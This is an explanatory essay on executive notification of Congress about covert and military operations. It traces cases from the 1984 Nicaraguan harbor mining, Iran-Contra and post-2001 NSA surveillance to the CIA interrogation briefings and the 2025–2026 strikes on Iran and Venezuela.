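In the fall of 1983, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence and the CIA seemed to have settled their differences over the contras. The committee had learned that the program was growing beyond what it first understood, and had asked for a new finding that spelled out the aims. It received one on September 20 and approved funds by a nearly unanimous vote. Congress then limited spending on the program to $24 million for the year. The committee's *Report of the Select Committee on Intelligence* (1984) attributes this agreement to close consultation with the executive branch, and describes how the agreement broke down within months.

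The CIA began mining Nicaragua's harbors in early January 1984. The law required CIA director William Casey to tell both congressional intelligence committees in advance about "any significant anticipated intelligence activity." According to a bulletin Casey sent to his employees, the House committee heard about the mining on January 31, but the Senate committee did not hear until March 8. The Senate committee's staff director told the New York Times (1984) that the CIA had asked for two delays.

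One sentence of the two-hour meeting on March 8 concerned the mines. It listed two harbors and an oil terminal where magnetic mines "have been placed," without identifying who placed them. Senators heard much the same sentence again on March 13. Someone listening closely could have assumed that the contras had laid the mines. Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a New York Democrat and the committee's vice chairman, later said that they were American mines, laid from an American ship under American command.

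Meanwhile, the administration was asking for another $21 million for the contras. During the Senate debate in early April, a member of the intelligence committee said that Reagan had approved the mining. Barry Goldwater, the committee's chairman, strongly denied it because he had never heard of it, but learned the next day that it was true. The *Wall Street Journal* exposed the CIA's role that month, according to the Levin Center's *Portraits in Oversight* (2022).

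On April 9 Goldwater wrote to Casey, and the letter soon reached the press. In *Goldwater Writes CIA Director Scorching Letter* (1984), he complained that he had had to apologize to his committee, while his House counterpart had known the facts all along. He called the mining an act of war and asked how senators could support the president's foreign policy without knowing what he was doing. "This is no way to run a railroad," he wrote. Goldwater supported the contra program and had once wanted Congress to know less about the CIA.

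The next day Casey gave the committee its first formal account of the mining, in a closed session that most senators attended. The Senate then voted 84 to 12 for a nonbinding resolution against spending any money on the mining.

On April 12 Casey told CIA employees that the agency had complied with the letter and the spirit of the law. Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, said the same day that the proper committees had received "every important detail." Three days later Moynihan announced that he would resign as vice chairman. On April 26 Casey apologized "profoundly" at a closed meeting and agreed that the committee had not received adequate and timely information, and Moynihan stayed on.

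Casey's original defense had some merit. The House committee had known for weeks, and one member of the Senate committee, Jake Garn of Utah, never accepted that Casey had failed to notify it. The Senate committee acknowledged in its report that some people might have thought it could have been more vigilant. But the law required notice beforehand, and a senator who noticed the sentence on March 8 and asked about it would still have been two months late.

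The legal disagreement concerned operations that grow. The law treated every new covert action as significant, but it did not clearly cover a drastic new step within a program the committees already knew about. On June 6, 1984, Casey signed an agreement with the committee, approved by Reagan, that dealt with this problem:

- The CIA would give advance notice of a step within an existing program if the step was significant in itself. Factors included its political sensitivity, the harm it might cause, the involvement of US personnel, and whether the president had approved it.
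- The committee would tell the CIA which kinds of activities in each program it wanted to hear about in advance.
- Each new finding would come with agreed written material and a briefing on agreed subjects.
- The full committee would receive a briefing every year on all covert actions under way.

The mining would have met several of these tests. Delays continued even after the agreement, and Casey had to accept time limits for the steps in the notification process. The 1986 compromise over the Gang of Eight came out of the same effort to settle procedures. The statute now requires that significant changes to an operation be reported.

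The mining also cost the administration money. The House refused the extra $21 million, and the Senate dropped it in July. In October Congress cut off military aid to the contras, and the Senate committee wrote that poor supervision of the program had "certainly contributed" to the cutoff.

### The arms sales to Iran

Reagan's staff responded to the cutoff by running their own secret contra program, about which Congress received only denials. In the summer of 1985 the same small group took on a second operation. Israel had proposed selling missiles to Iran in return for the release of seven Americans held hostage in Lebanon. Secretary of State George Shultz and Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger repeatedly objected, partly because the United States had an arms embargo on Iran and considered it a sponsor of terrorism.

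The congressional Iran-Contra committees' *Excerpts of the Report of Congressional Committees Investigating the Iran-Contra Affair* (1987) sets out the sequence:

1. In August and September 1985, with Reagan's approval, Israel shipped 504 antitank missiles to Iran. One hostage was freed. Reagan had signed no finding and did not notify Congress.
2. In November Israel shipped 18 antiaircraft missiles, and Iran's allies released no one.
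3. In early December Reagan signed a finding meant to authorize the November shipment after the fact. It described a plain exchange of arms for hostages. John Poindexter, who had succeeded McFarlane as national security adviser, destroyed it a year later because he thought it would embarrass the president.
4. On January 6, 1986, Reagan signed a finding for more shipments. The CIA's general counsel warned that further sales through Israel might violate the law on arms exports.
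5. On January 17 Reagan signed a new finding, and the United States began selling the missiles directly.

In the January 17 finding, Reagan cited the operation's "extreme sensitivity and security risks" and directed Casey not to report it to Congress "until I otherwise direct" (Associated Press, *Text of Reagan 'Finding' That OKd Arms Sale*, 1987). The finding set no date for the "timely" notice that the law still required.

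In February 1986 the United States sold Iran 1,000 antitank missiles at a profit of more than $6 million, part of which went to the contras. McFarlane flew to Tehran in May with spare parts for antiaircraft missiles and came back without the hostages. By early November, Iran's allies had released only three Americans, one in 1985 and, more than nine months later, two in 1986.

Parts of the executive branch knew little more than Congress did. As McFarlane's mission to Tehran was starting, Poindexter told Shultz that the Iran initiative was over.

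A Beirut weekly, *Ash-Shiraa*, broke the story on November 3, 1986, 290 days after Reagan signed the finding. On November 21 Casey briefed both committees in closed session. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawmakers Angry After Iran Briefing*, Casey told them that the president had not been obliged to inform them and had ordered him in the finding to keep silent. Poindexter spoke to congressional leaders for an hour and a half that day and left no time for questions. Dave Durenberger, the Minnesota Republican who then chaired the Senate committee, concluded that officials "had no intention of informing us" until the story became public.

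The House majority leader, Jim Wright, asked Casey whether the administration was running any other covert operation without Congress's knowledge. Casey said no. Four days later the attorney general announced that profits from the arms sales had gone to the contras.

### Was secrecy necessary?

Officials said a leak could have endangered the hostages. Publicity might also have ended the negotiations, because neither government wanted its own people to know it was dealing with the other. Congressional sources told the *Los Angeles Times* that the administration had long suspected Durenberger and Patrick Leahy, the committee's senior Democrat, of talking to the press.

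The congressional Iran-Contra committees rejected this explanation in the notification chapter of their report, *Iran-Contra Affair* (1987). They pointed out that the hostages were valuable to their captors only while alive. They also listed people who knew what Congress did not: Iranian and Israeli officials, private Israeli businessmen, American citizens without security clearances, and an Iranian middleman who had failed several CIA lie detector tests. The secret came out in Beirut before Congress had been told.

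The sales could not have happened unless some of those people knew about them, whereas Congress did not need to know. But the government had accepted far larger risks than telling eight leaders. Durenberger and Leahy made this point in a letter asking Reagan why he would send McFarlane to Tehran and then call it too dangerous to inform Congress. The investigators thought the real motive for secrecy was that officials expected Congress to object and knew that Shultz and Weinberger would not defend the plan. They suggested that the administration might have dropped the plan rather than disclose it. If so, following the notification rule would have stopped the sales without a vote in Congress.

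The investigation led to changes in the law, though Congress did not adopt everything the committees wanted. President George H. W. Bush vetoed an earlier version of the 1991 law, which Conner notes was the first presidential veto of an intelligence authorization bill.

| Recommended in 1987 | The law since 1991 |
|---|---|
| Every finding is in writing, and the president signs it before the action starts or within 48 hours in an emergency | Adopted |
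| A finding cannot authorize a violation of a statute | Adopted |
| A finding names the agencies taking part and discloses the use of third parties, whose identities Congress learns | Adopted, but the finding need not identify the third party |
| Congress hears of a covert action no later than 48 hours after the finding | "In a timely fashion," without a number of days |
| A finding lapses after a year unless the president renews it | Not adopted |
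| Asking another country or a private citizen to carry out a covert action counts as a covert action | Dropped after Bush's veto |

The December 1985 finding would be illegal today because it approved a shipment that had already happened. The January 1986 finding is harder to classify. The administration did not tell Congress about it for 290 days, far longer than the few days the 1991 conferees had in mind, but the statute still sets no deadline.

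Few officials faced serious consequences for the secrecy itself. In June 1992, a grand jury indicted Weinberger, who had opposed the arms sales from the start, on five counts of obstruction, perjury and false statements. Bush pardoned him that Christmas Eve, less than two weeks before his trial, according to *Chapter 27* of the independent counsel's final report.

### Military operations and the War Powers Resolution

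The Gang of Eight provision applies only to covert actions. If the president sends bombers to another country and announces it on television that night, the operation is a military one, and the main law on telling Congress is the War Powers Resolution. Congress passed it over President Nixon's veto in 1973, during the Vietnam War. It has three main requirements:

- The president must consult Congress "in every possible instance" before sending US forces into hostilities.
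- He must report in writing to the Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate within 48 hours.
- He must end the operation after 60 days unless Congress has authorized it, although he can take up to 30 more days to withdraw forces safely.

The War Powers Resolution does not say how many members the president must consult, and it does not mention the Gang of Eight. Presidents usually call the eight before a major attack, but they do so by custom. Presidents of both parties have questioned whether Congress can constitutionally impose the resolution's 60-day limit. Notifying the eight also does not settle a separate, older dispute over whether the president can start a war without a vote of Congress, which has the constitutional power to declare war.

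### Iran, June 2025

On June 21, 2025, US aircraft bombed three Iranian nuclear sites. House Speaker Mike Johnson and Senate Majority Leader John Thune, both Republicans, knew beforehand. Ferris and Rimmer reported in a CNN story, *Trump administration briefed top Republicans before Iran strikes, but not some Democrats*, that Senate Minority Leader Chuck Schumer, a Democrat, received a call a little less than an hour before the attack. The caller said that military action was imminent but did not name the country. Officials tried several times to call House Minority Leader Hakeem Jeffries, also a Democrat, but reached him only after the bombing.

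The senior Democrats on the intelligence committees, Senator Mark Warner of Virginia and Representative Jim Himes of Connecticut, did not learn of the attack until it was over. The Washington Examiner's *Hakeem Jeffries says 'Gang of Eight' has yet to be briefed* quotes Himes as saying, "I learned about this strike last night on Twitter." In *Senate Intel Vice Chair Warner on Trump's Decision to Launch Direct Strikes*, Warner (2025) criticized Trump for acting "without consulting Congress."

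The White House said it had made bipartisan "courtesy calls." Its press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, named Schumer and Jeffries but not Warner or Himes, according to NewsNation's *White House says it tried reaching Dem leaders before Iran strike*. Johnson argued that the danger was too urgent to wait for Congress to act. That is a reason not to hold a vote, but it does not explain why there was time to call only some of the eight.

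Early reports exaggerated the partisan split in who was notified. CNN first said that Schumer had learned of the attack afterwards, but corrected this when the White House objected. PolitiFact's *Did Trump violate War Powers Act by bombing Iran* says Democrats were kept in the dark and calls this a break with longstanding precedent. The corrected CNN account still shows that no Democrat received meaningful notice. It does not include when the two Republican committee chairmen, Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Rick Crawford, found out. If they also learned late, the administration may have been favoring party leaders over committee leaders as well as Republicans over Democrats.

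### The boat strikes

On September 2, 2025, US forces killed 11 people when they destroyed a boat in the Caribbean that the administration said was carrying drugs from Venezuela. Many more strikes followed there and in the Pacific. Trump announced the first one, so it was not a covert action. In October he said he had also authorized CIA operations in Venezuela, which would need a finding if they went beyond gathering intelligence.

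The clearest case of officials informing only one party came in late October, when they briefed a group of Republican senators on the strikes without inviting Democrats. Warner protested publicly. The following week Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth briefed congressional leaders from both parties.

By then the War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit was approaching. The administration argued that the limit did not apply because the people on the boats could hardly endanger US forces, so the strikes were not "hostilities." The Obama administration had made a similar argument about its air campaign in Libya in 2011. The resolution does not define "hostilities," and under this interpretation it limits operations less when they pose less risk to Americans.

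### Venezuela, January 2026

Overnight on January 2–3, 2026, US forces bombed Caracas and captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. The administration told nobody in Congress beforehand. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that notice could have endangered the mission and service members' lives. He briefed the Gang of Eight on January 5, according to the Washington Examiner's *Rubio alerted Gang of Eight before Iran attack* (2026).

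Rubio's reason is serious. A raid to seize one man works only if he is where the raiders expect him, and a hint of it could have sent Maduro into hiding or alerted his guards. President Carter made much the same judgment before the 1980 hostage rescue attempt. But Rubio's argument is a better reason to withhold the time and place from Congress than to withhold the whole idea. The administration could have asked the eight leaders weeks earlier what they thought of removing Maduro by force.

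The war with Iran soon provided a comparison.

### Iran, February 2026

On Tuesday, February 24, 2026, Rubio briefed the Gang of Eight about Iran for an hour. Schumer said afterward that the administration had to "make its case" to the country. On Friday night Rubio called the eight to tell them an attack was coming, and he reached seven. The *Washington Post* reported that Himes did not pick up. The United States and Israel attacked early on Saturday, and the Pentagon notified the armed services committees after the strikes had begun.

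Leavitt described the calls as "congressional notification" in a statement quoted in Mediaite's *WH Says 'Gang of Eight' Was Notified Ahead of US-Israeli Strikes*. They did not amount to a request for approval. OPB reported in *Iran strikes were launched without approval from Congress, deeply dividing lawmakers* (2026) that the administration started the attack, which aimed to overthrow Iran's government, without a vote in Congress.

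The table shows when each of the eight heard about the three attacks.

| Member | Iran, June 2025 | Venezuela, January 2026 | Iran, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson (R), House Speaker | Before | After | Before |
| Thune (R), Senate majority leader | Before | After | Before |
| Crawford (R), House committee chair | Not reported | After | Before |
| Cotton (R), Senate committee chair | Not reported | After | Before |
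| Schumer (D), Senate minority leader | Less than an hour before, without the country's name | After | Before |
| Jeffries (D), House minority leader | After; earlier calls did not reach him | After | Before |
| Warner (D), Senate committee vice chair | After | After | Before |
| Himes (D), House committee ranking member | After | After | Reportedly missed the call on the night |

The administration favored Republicans in its June 2025 notifications and in the October briefing on the boat strikes. For the other two attacks, it treated the parties alike, either telling neither or trying to tell both.

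The February calls apparently did not give the attack away, which weakens the claim that the eight cannot keep an operation secret for a few hours. Rubio's reasoning about Venezuela could still hold, because Iran had much more warning from other sources. Trump had sent a carrier group to the region and was publicly threatening Iran with "very steep" consequences if nuclear talks failed. Maduro would have learned a good deal more from a leak about Caracas than Iran would have from a leak about the February attack.

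The better notice members received in February gave them little added control. In 2025, PolitiFact quoted the military historian Lance Janda as saying that the majority party largely determines how Congress reacts to a president's use of force, and he expected a Republican Congress to leave Trump alone. The Senate passed a resolution against the war in June 2026, but the Washington Examiner's *Senate rebukes Iran war with largely symbolic resolution* indicates that it could accomplish little. In September a briefing dominated by the war angered members of both parties, according to Roll Call's *Pentagon official's 'contemptuous' briefing sparks bipartisan ire* (2026).

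### The complaint against Tulsi Gabbard

Congress also depends on employees of the intelligence agencies to report wrongdoing. In May 2025, one employee filed a complaint alleging that Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director of National Intelligence, had blocked the routine distribution of an NSA intelligence report and taken the report directly to the White House. Congress did not receive the complaint until February 2026. Warner accused those responsible for the delay of trying to "bury the complaint," according to Legis1 (2026), a service that tracks Congress. The Senate committee planned to discuss the matter in a closed briefing on February 11.

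Federal law gives the intelligence community's inspector general 14 days to decide whether an urgent complaint appears credible. If it does, the inspector general sends it to the director, who has seven days to send it to the two intelligence committees. If this timetable had applied, Congress would have seen the complaint by about June 2025.

The inspector general's office said it had not found the specific allegations against Gabbard credible. When a complaint is not found credible, the employee can still take it to the committees, but must first get the director's instructions on how to do so securely. The law sets no deadline for the director to issue them. Gabbard's office called the complaint baseless. She denied hiding it and said she had learned only in December that she needed to provide instructions.

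The procedure is badly designed for a complaint against the director because it lets the accused official decide when the employee can speak to Congress. The complaint may have been weak, and a report this highly classified does need careful handling. But even if Gabbard followed the law throughout, the committees had to wait nine months to judge the allegations for themselves.

### Breaking the law and using its gaps

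The Iran-Contra investigators wrote in 1987 that the secret support for the contras "violated" the notification law and that the silence about Iran "abused" the flexibility Congress had built into it. For Iran, the president used a power to delay notice that the law gave him and put the decision in writing, but he relied on a vague word in the law to delay far longer than Congress had intended. He signed no finding for the contra operation and made no decision to delay notice of it. The staff ran the operation and lied when the committees asked about it.

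Lying is usually good evidence of defiance, because an official with a legal reason to withhold something can give that reason or decline to answer. The mining falls somewhere between defiance and a legal disagreement. Casey could have argued that the mines were part of a program he had already reported, but he did not make that argument to the committee in advance. He gave one vague sentence about the mining, claimed full compliance, and two weeks later conceded that the committee was right.

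In its 2025 and 2026 operations, the administration mostly relied on gaps in the law. It broke with custom by calling Johnson and not Warner, but no statute entitled either of them to a call. Its critics have a stronger legal case under the War Powers Resolution, since it is hard to see how a vague call to Schumer an hour before an attack amounted to consulting Congress. The dispute over the boat strikes depends on the meaning of "hostilities," which the resolution doesn't define.

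Congress can narrow a gap in the law by rewriting it, as it did in 1991, but tighter wording does much less to stop officials who are prepared to lie. In a passage Conner quotes, the majority of the Iran-Contra investigators blamed the affair on people who failed to observe the law, not on "deficiencies in existing law."

The Valdoria example shows how the remedies differ. Suppose the president signs a finding in March to bribe the customs clerk, orders the CIA not to report it, and says nothing until a newspaper prints the story in December. Congress could prevent a repeat by replacing the requirement of "timely" notice with a 48-hour deadline. Suppose instead that nobody signs a finding, and in June the CIA's director assures the committees that the agency has never dealt with a clerk in Valdoria. Existing law forbids both the operation and the lie, so Congress would need an investigation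 or a prosecution. If the Navy openly sinks the ship carrying the missiles, the covert action rules do not apply, and the eight leaders have no statutory right to a phone call unless Congress adds one to the War Powers Resolution.

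## What were members told about warrantless surveillance after 2001?

On October 4, 2001, three weeks after the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush authorized the NSA to intercept certain communications inside the United States without a court order. The program, code-named STELLAR WIND, ran for more than five years. Bush's officials began briefing a few members of Congress within three weeks of the authorization, whereas Reagan had told Congress nothing about his arms sales to Iran. The administration later cited these briefings as proof that Congress had known about the program and gone along with it, which several of the members disputed.

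Much of the evidence comes from a review that Congress ordered in 2008 from the inspectors general, or internal watchdogs, of the Justice and Defense Departments, the CIA, the NSA and ODNI. The main public account is their *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009). Their full report went to the oversight committees, but the public saw none of it until the government released a partly declassified version in April 2015, according to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General (2019).

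### What the NSA collected

The NSA Office of the Inspector General (2009), in a draft of its part of the review, lists four kinds of material:

- the content of phone calls;
- the content of email and other Internet communications;
- telephone metadata, such as which number called which, when and for how long;
- Internet metadata, such as the addresses an email came from and went to.

The NSA could collect the content of a communication if there was probable cause to believe that one party was involved in international terrorism or, in the first months, was in Afghanistan. It gathered metadata in bulk so that analysts could start with a suspect's phone number and trace its contacts. The NSA estimated that analysts would see only about one in every four million of the phone records in the database (full report by the five inspectors general, 2009). Three companies could give the NSA access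 to about 81 percent of calls into and out of the United States, and all three agreed to help.

The program bypassed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which generally required an order from a special court before the government could intercept communications on a wire inside the United States. The NSA considered this process too slow. Data arrived four to six weeks on average after the agency requested ordinary surveillance, and more than a day after a request even in an emergency.

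The administration could have asked Congress to change the law. In the days after the attacks, the House committee asked the NSA to help draft an amendment that would let the president conduct such surveillance without a court order. On September 20 the NSA's general counsel asked the White House whether the idea had merit, but the inspectors general found no record of a reply. The NSA draft mentions anecdotal evidence that officials feared a public debate would expose sources and methods. Instead, John Yoo, a Justice Department lawyer, wrote a secret memo arguing that FISA could not restrict the president's constitutional power to conduct such searches.

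### Who knew, and when

Michael Hayden, the NSA's director, thought the program was legal but worried about the politics, and he pressed the White House to let him inform Congress. It agreed after some hesitation. He needed its approval for each member he wanted to brief. The main dates are:

| Date | What members heard |
|---|---|
| October 2, 2001 | Hayden briefs the House committee, and phones members of the Senate committee, about expanded surveillance under the NSA's existing powers. Bush has not yet authorized the new program. |
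| October 25, 2001 | Hayden and White House officials brief the Gang of Four: Porter Goss and Nancy Pelosi from the House, and Bob Graham and Richard Shelby from the Senate. |
| By June 2002 | Two more senators, Daniel Inouye and Ted Stevens, have clearance for the program. |
| July 17, 2003 | Jay Rockefeller, the Senate committee's vice chairman, has his first briefing. |
| March 10, 2004 | Vice President Dick Cheney and other officials meet the Gang of Eight at the White House. |
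| December 2005 | The *New York Times* reveals part of the program. |
| May 17, 2006 | The administration briefs both full committees for the first time. |

The October 2 briefing covered Hayden's decision in September to begin targeting foreign phone numbers linked to terrorists on connections between the United States and other countries. It is easy to mistake for notice of the much broader collection program that Bush authorized two days later, but most of the members learned nothing about that program for years.

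The inspectors general count about 49 briefings for members and their staff between October 25, 2001, and January 17, 2007, only 17 of them before the *Times* story. Officials held about one briefing every three months while the program was secret and about one every 12 days afterwards. A list declassified in May 2006 shows that 31 members had been briefed in 30 sessions by then, never more than a dozen at a time, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *First congressional briefings on NSA surveillance given*.

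At least 12 members knew about the surveillance before it was disclosed: the six cleared by June 2002, Rockefeller, and five others who attended the 2004 meeting. The total was probably slightly higher, because Peter Hoekstra and Harry Reid had since joined the Gang of Eight.

The executive branch gave access to far more of its own people than to people in Congress. By June 2002 more than 500 people had clearance for the program, and by January 2007 the total was 3,033, of whom 60 worked in Congress. Even setting aside the dispute over whether such programs were covert actions, the NSA program would have failed the 1991 conferees' test, which called for access to be limited just as strictly within the executive branch. Analysts needed access to do their jobs, which explains much of the difference.

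The White House most tightly restricted access for people who might have questioned the surveillance program's legality. Until May 2003, it cleared only three Justice Department officials outside the FBI, including John Yoo and Attorney General John Ashcroft. The NSA's inspector general had no access until August 2002, and for four years the White House let only one judge on the surveillance court, its presiding judge, know about the program.

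### Rockefeller's letter

Rockefeller, a West Virginia Democrat, had been vice chairman since January 2003. In a statement reproduced in AMERICAblog's *Bush lied during his press conference* (2005), his office said he first learned of the program on July 17. He wrote to Cheney the same day. According to the Norman Lear Center's *Read Rockefeller's Letter*, he wrote by hand because nobody at the briefing could tell anyone else about it, even a typist. He kept a sealed copy.

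Rockefeller told Cheney that the activities raised "profound oversight issues," and Media Matters (2006) notes that he was also concerned about how much the briefing had disclosed. In a passage quoted in emptywheel's *Jay Rockefeller's Surveillance Machines* (2010), Rockefeller wrote that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer. Given the security restrictions and his inability to consult staff or counsel, he felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse these activities."

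He still seems to have understood that the program involved large amounts of data, since he compared it to a data-mining project that the Senate was then moving to defund. When Bush confirmed the program in 2005, he acknowledged only the interception of international communications involving suspected terrorists.

A second lawyer might have helped Rockefeller. Patrick Philbin, who replaced Yoo as the attorney general's adviser on the program in 2003, noticed that Yoo had treated FISA as if it did not cover wartime, although it allows surveillance without a court order for 15 days after Congress declares war. A committee lawyer who knew the statute could have spotted the same omission, but only after reading Yoo's memo, which the White House was keeping from almost everyone. Even the NSA's general counsel told investigators that he had yet to see the full text.

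Some companies got further with their legal questions than Rockefeller did. In June 2003 the general counsel of one of the NSA's partners asked Attorney General Ashcroft for a written opinion on the program. Ashcroft replied by letter on August 8 that the request for help was lawful and directed the company to comply. An Internet company that the NSA approached in 2002 had declined to take part over liability concerns. The companies had lawyers who knew about the program, and the NSA needed their cooperation but not Rockefeller's.

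### The meeting of March 10, 2004

By early 2004 Philbin and Jack Goldsmith, the head of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, had concluded that Yoo's memos misdescribed some of the NSA's activities and gave no legal basis for them. The department found that FISA prohibited the NSA's bulk collection of Internet metadata. Bush had been renewing the program every 30 to 60 days, and Ashcroft had certified each renewal as lawful. The current authorization would expire on March 11. Ashcroft was in the hospital with severe pancreatitis, and his deputy, James Comey, who was acting in his place, refused to certify another renewal.

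On March 10 Bush told Cheney to call in congressional leaders and inform them of the impasse. All eight met Cheney, Hayden, White House counsel Alberto Gonzales and other officials in the Situation Room that afternoon. They were:

- from the House, Speaker Dennis Hastert, Minority Leader Pelosi, and the intelligence committee's Goss and Jane Harman;
- from the Senate, Majority Leader Bill Frist, Minority Leader Tom Daschle, and the intelligence committee's Pat Roberts and Rockefeller.

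The White House invited nobody from the Justice Department, so the leaders could hear the department's objections only from other officials, some of whom had spent days trying to overcome them. The next day, FBI director Robert Mueller told the White House chief of staff that leaving the department out contributed to a "strong perception" of an "end run" around Comey.

Participants disagree about what the leaders said. Gonzales told investigators that individual members raised concerns but that the consensus was to continue. He had told the Senate much the same in July 2007, adding "at least for now." Pelosi, Rockefeller and Daschle then issued statements denying there had been a consensus, and Pelosi's office said she had made her disagreement clear. Hayden remembered the members as supportive. The inspectors general did not interview the members because they considered the question outside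 their review.

Gonzales had handwritten notes of the meeting, and Hayden's memory supports him, but both men had an interest in showing that Congress had agreed. The three Democrats had an equally clear interest in distancing themselves from a program that had become controversial. The accounts may also conflict less than they seem to, because members could have expressed disagreement without demanding that the NSA stop, and officials who wanted approval could have taken that as consent.

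On the evening of March 10, Gonzales went to Ashcroft's hospital room to get his signature, but Ashcroft refused and said Comey was in charge. The next day, Bush renewed the program with only Gonzales's certification, and Hayden had to decide whether to continue it without the attorney general's approval. He continued, citing the program's value, the advice of the NSA's lawyers, and the support of the members he had briefed.

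Comey, Goldsmith and Mueller all considered resigning. On March 19 Bush withdrew the authority to collect Internet metadata in bulk, and the NSA stopped a week later. A few officials who could read the legal memos, and whose resignations would have been hard to explain, had changed the program within days, while more than two years of congressional briefings had no comparable effect.

Gonzales later added to the confusion about the subject of the dispute. In 2006 he testified that there had been no serious disagreement about the program Bush had confirmed, and in 2007 he said that the dispute had concerned "other intelligence activities." Faiz Shakir (2007), writing for the liberal site ThinkProgress, pointed out that the administration had itself listed the March 10 meeting as a briefing on the confirmed program. The Justice Department's inspector general found that Gonzales's testimony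 was inaccurate and had the effect of misleading Congress, though he had not intended it to. The confirmed and unconfirmed activities were parts of one program, which Bush had approved in a single document.

### Did the briefed members consent?

Hayden said that no member at any of his briefings suggested that the NSA should stop. He said he did more than "flip through slides" and stayed as long as members had questions. The NSA also answered follow-up questions from Inouye, Stevens, Pelosi and Rockefeller. In HuffPost's *Bush's Secret Spy Programs*, Hayden says he made a point of conveying the program's scope: "They've got to know this is bigger than a bread box."

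Rockefeller replied in December 2005 that the administration had never given briefed members "an opportunity to either approve or disapprove" the program, according to a statement quoted by Progress Pond. Harman made a related complaint in her letter to Bush.

Republicans accused Rockefeller of making excuses. Roberts, who chaired the Senate committee, said a senator has significant tools for influencing the executive branch and "feigning helplessness is not one of those tools" (The Washington Times, 2005). Cheney said Rockefeller had not objected at the briefing, and he dismissed the letter as "a bit of a CYA letter," written to protect its author from blame (The Hill's *Cheney Calls Rockefeller Wiretap Objection A 'CYA'*).

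Cheney has a point, since Rockefeller kept a sealed copy of his letter, presumably to prove later that he had objected. But Rockefeller wrote the letter on the day of the briefing, more than two years before the public knew about the program. Roberts is right that Rockefeller had other options, including telling the rest of the committee, though that would have broken the administration's terms.

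Hayden's claim that nobody asked him to stop may well be true, but it is weak evidence that members consented, because those who could not judge whether the program was legal had little basis for demanding its end. They were also poorly placed to judge its value. Officials called the program critically important, but the Justice Department's inspector general later found that it had generally played a limited role in the FBI's counterterrorism work.

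Comey also doubted that the briefings were enough. On March 16, 2004, he advised the White House that some of the continuing activities raised "serious issues" about congressional notification, especially because the president was claiming the power to override an act of Congress. If a president secretly sets aside a statute and informs only a dozen members, more than 500 others will still believe the law is in force.

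### What changed after the disclosure

In the months after the *Times* story, the administration briefed a wider group of members, but it did not brief both full committees until May 2006, when Bush nominated Hayden to lead the CIA. Roberts insisted that every member of his committee needed to understand the program before the confirmation hearing, according to the Office of Senator Pat Roberts' *Senator Roberts Convinces White House to Allow Full Intelligence Committee*. Bush agreed, and the briefings took place the day before the hearing.

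Some Republicans were still unhappy. In a June 2006 committee letter, Arlen Specter, the Pennsylvania Republican who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, told Cheney that the administration's position rejected the practice of having judges approve wiretaps and denigrated the authority of Congress.

Meanwhile, the administration was moving the program under the surveillance court. The court had approved the bulk collection of Internet metadata in July 2004, under a different legal theory. It approved the bulk collection of telephone metadata in May 2006, after one company grew uneasy about handing over records without a court order. In January 2007 it approved the interception of content, and Bush let his last authorization expire on February 1.

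The new arrangement cut the number of foreign phone numbers and addresses the NSA was monitoring from 11,000 to 3,000, and the agency found the paperwork unsustainable. Congress passed a temporary fix, the Protect America Act, in August 2007. The FISA Amendments Act of July 2008 replaced it and contained Section 702, the power that lapsed in June 2026.

The inspectors general concluded that the 2008 law gave the government even broader authority to intercept international communications than Bush had claimed for the part of the program he acknowledged. This suggests that the administration did not have to avoid Congress to get the powers it wanted. It also suggests that a better-informed Congress would probably not have ended the surveillance, and might instead have legalized much of it several years earlier, with a court supervising the collection.

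## What were members told about the CIA's interrogation program?

The surveillance briefings left little evidence of what officials said. There is more evidence of what they told members about the CIA's interrogation of terrorism suspects, which began in 2002, because the Senate committee later compared what its members had heard with the agency's internal records.

The CIA held at least 119 people in secret prisons and used what it called enhanced interrogation techniques on at least 39 of them. Interrogators slammed prisoners into walls, kept some awake for as long as 180 hours, and waterboarded others, pouring water over their faces to make them feel they were drowning. For four years the agency described these methods to only a few members of Congress. By September 6, 2006, when both full intelligence committees heard about them, the CIA had already taken custody of 117 of the 119 prisoners.

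These figures come from the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Committee Study of the Central Intelligence Agency's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014), the public summary of a classified report more than ten times as long. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the study, and six Republican members dissented.

### Four years of briefings

Six days after the September 11 attacks, President Bush authorized the CIA to capture and detain people who posed a serious threat to Americans. His written authorization did not mention interrogation. At first the agency was fairly open with the Senate committee. In late 2001 a senior official promised to tell the committee about every person the CIA detained. In February 2002 committee staff asked why there had been no legal review of the new powers. One participant called that discussion "the only peer review" the agency's lawyers had taken part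 in, and said it had helped clarify what the law allowed.

The CIA told the committee much less once it had prisoners:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| April 18, 2002 | The CIA tells the Senate committee it has "no current plans to develop a detention facility." It is already holding its first prisoner, Abu Zubaydah, in one. |
| August 2002 | The Justice Department approves ten techniques, and interrogators use them on Abu Zubaydah around the clock for 17 days. The CIA considers briefing the Senate committee but does not. |
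| September 4, 2002 | The CIA briefs the House committee's leaders, Porter Goss and Nancy Pelosi. |
| September 27, 2002 | It briefs the Senate committee's leaders, Bob Graham and Richard Shelby. |
| February 2003 | It briefs Pat Roberts, the Senate committee's new chairman, and then Goss and Jane Harman. |
| July 2004 | It briefs the leaders of both committees while seeking renewed legal approval for the techniques. |
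| October–November 2005 | It briefs several Republican senators outside the intelligence committee while Congress debates limits on the treatment of prisoners. |
| March 15, 2006 | Goss, now the CIA's director, discusses detention with the full Senate committee but does not brief it on the techniques. |
| September 6, 2006 | Michael Hayden, Goss's successor, briefs both full committees on the techniques. Hours later Bush tells the public about the program. |

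After his briefing, Graham asked for committee staff to visit the interrogation sites and interview the interrogators. CIA officials discussed how to "get off the hook on the cheap" and put off the next briefing until Graham had left the committee in January 2003. Harman also wrote to the agency about interrogation. According to the ACLU's *Chronology of Videotapes* (2009), the CIA's top lawyer replied that "it would be fair to assume" that the executive branch had addressed the policy and legal questions.

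Even Roberts, who supported the program, could not find out where the prisons were. When he visited Guantanamo Bay in July 2005, the CIA told its employees there not to brief him about its detention facility on the base.

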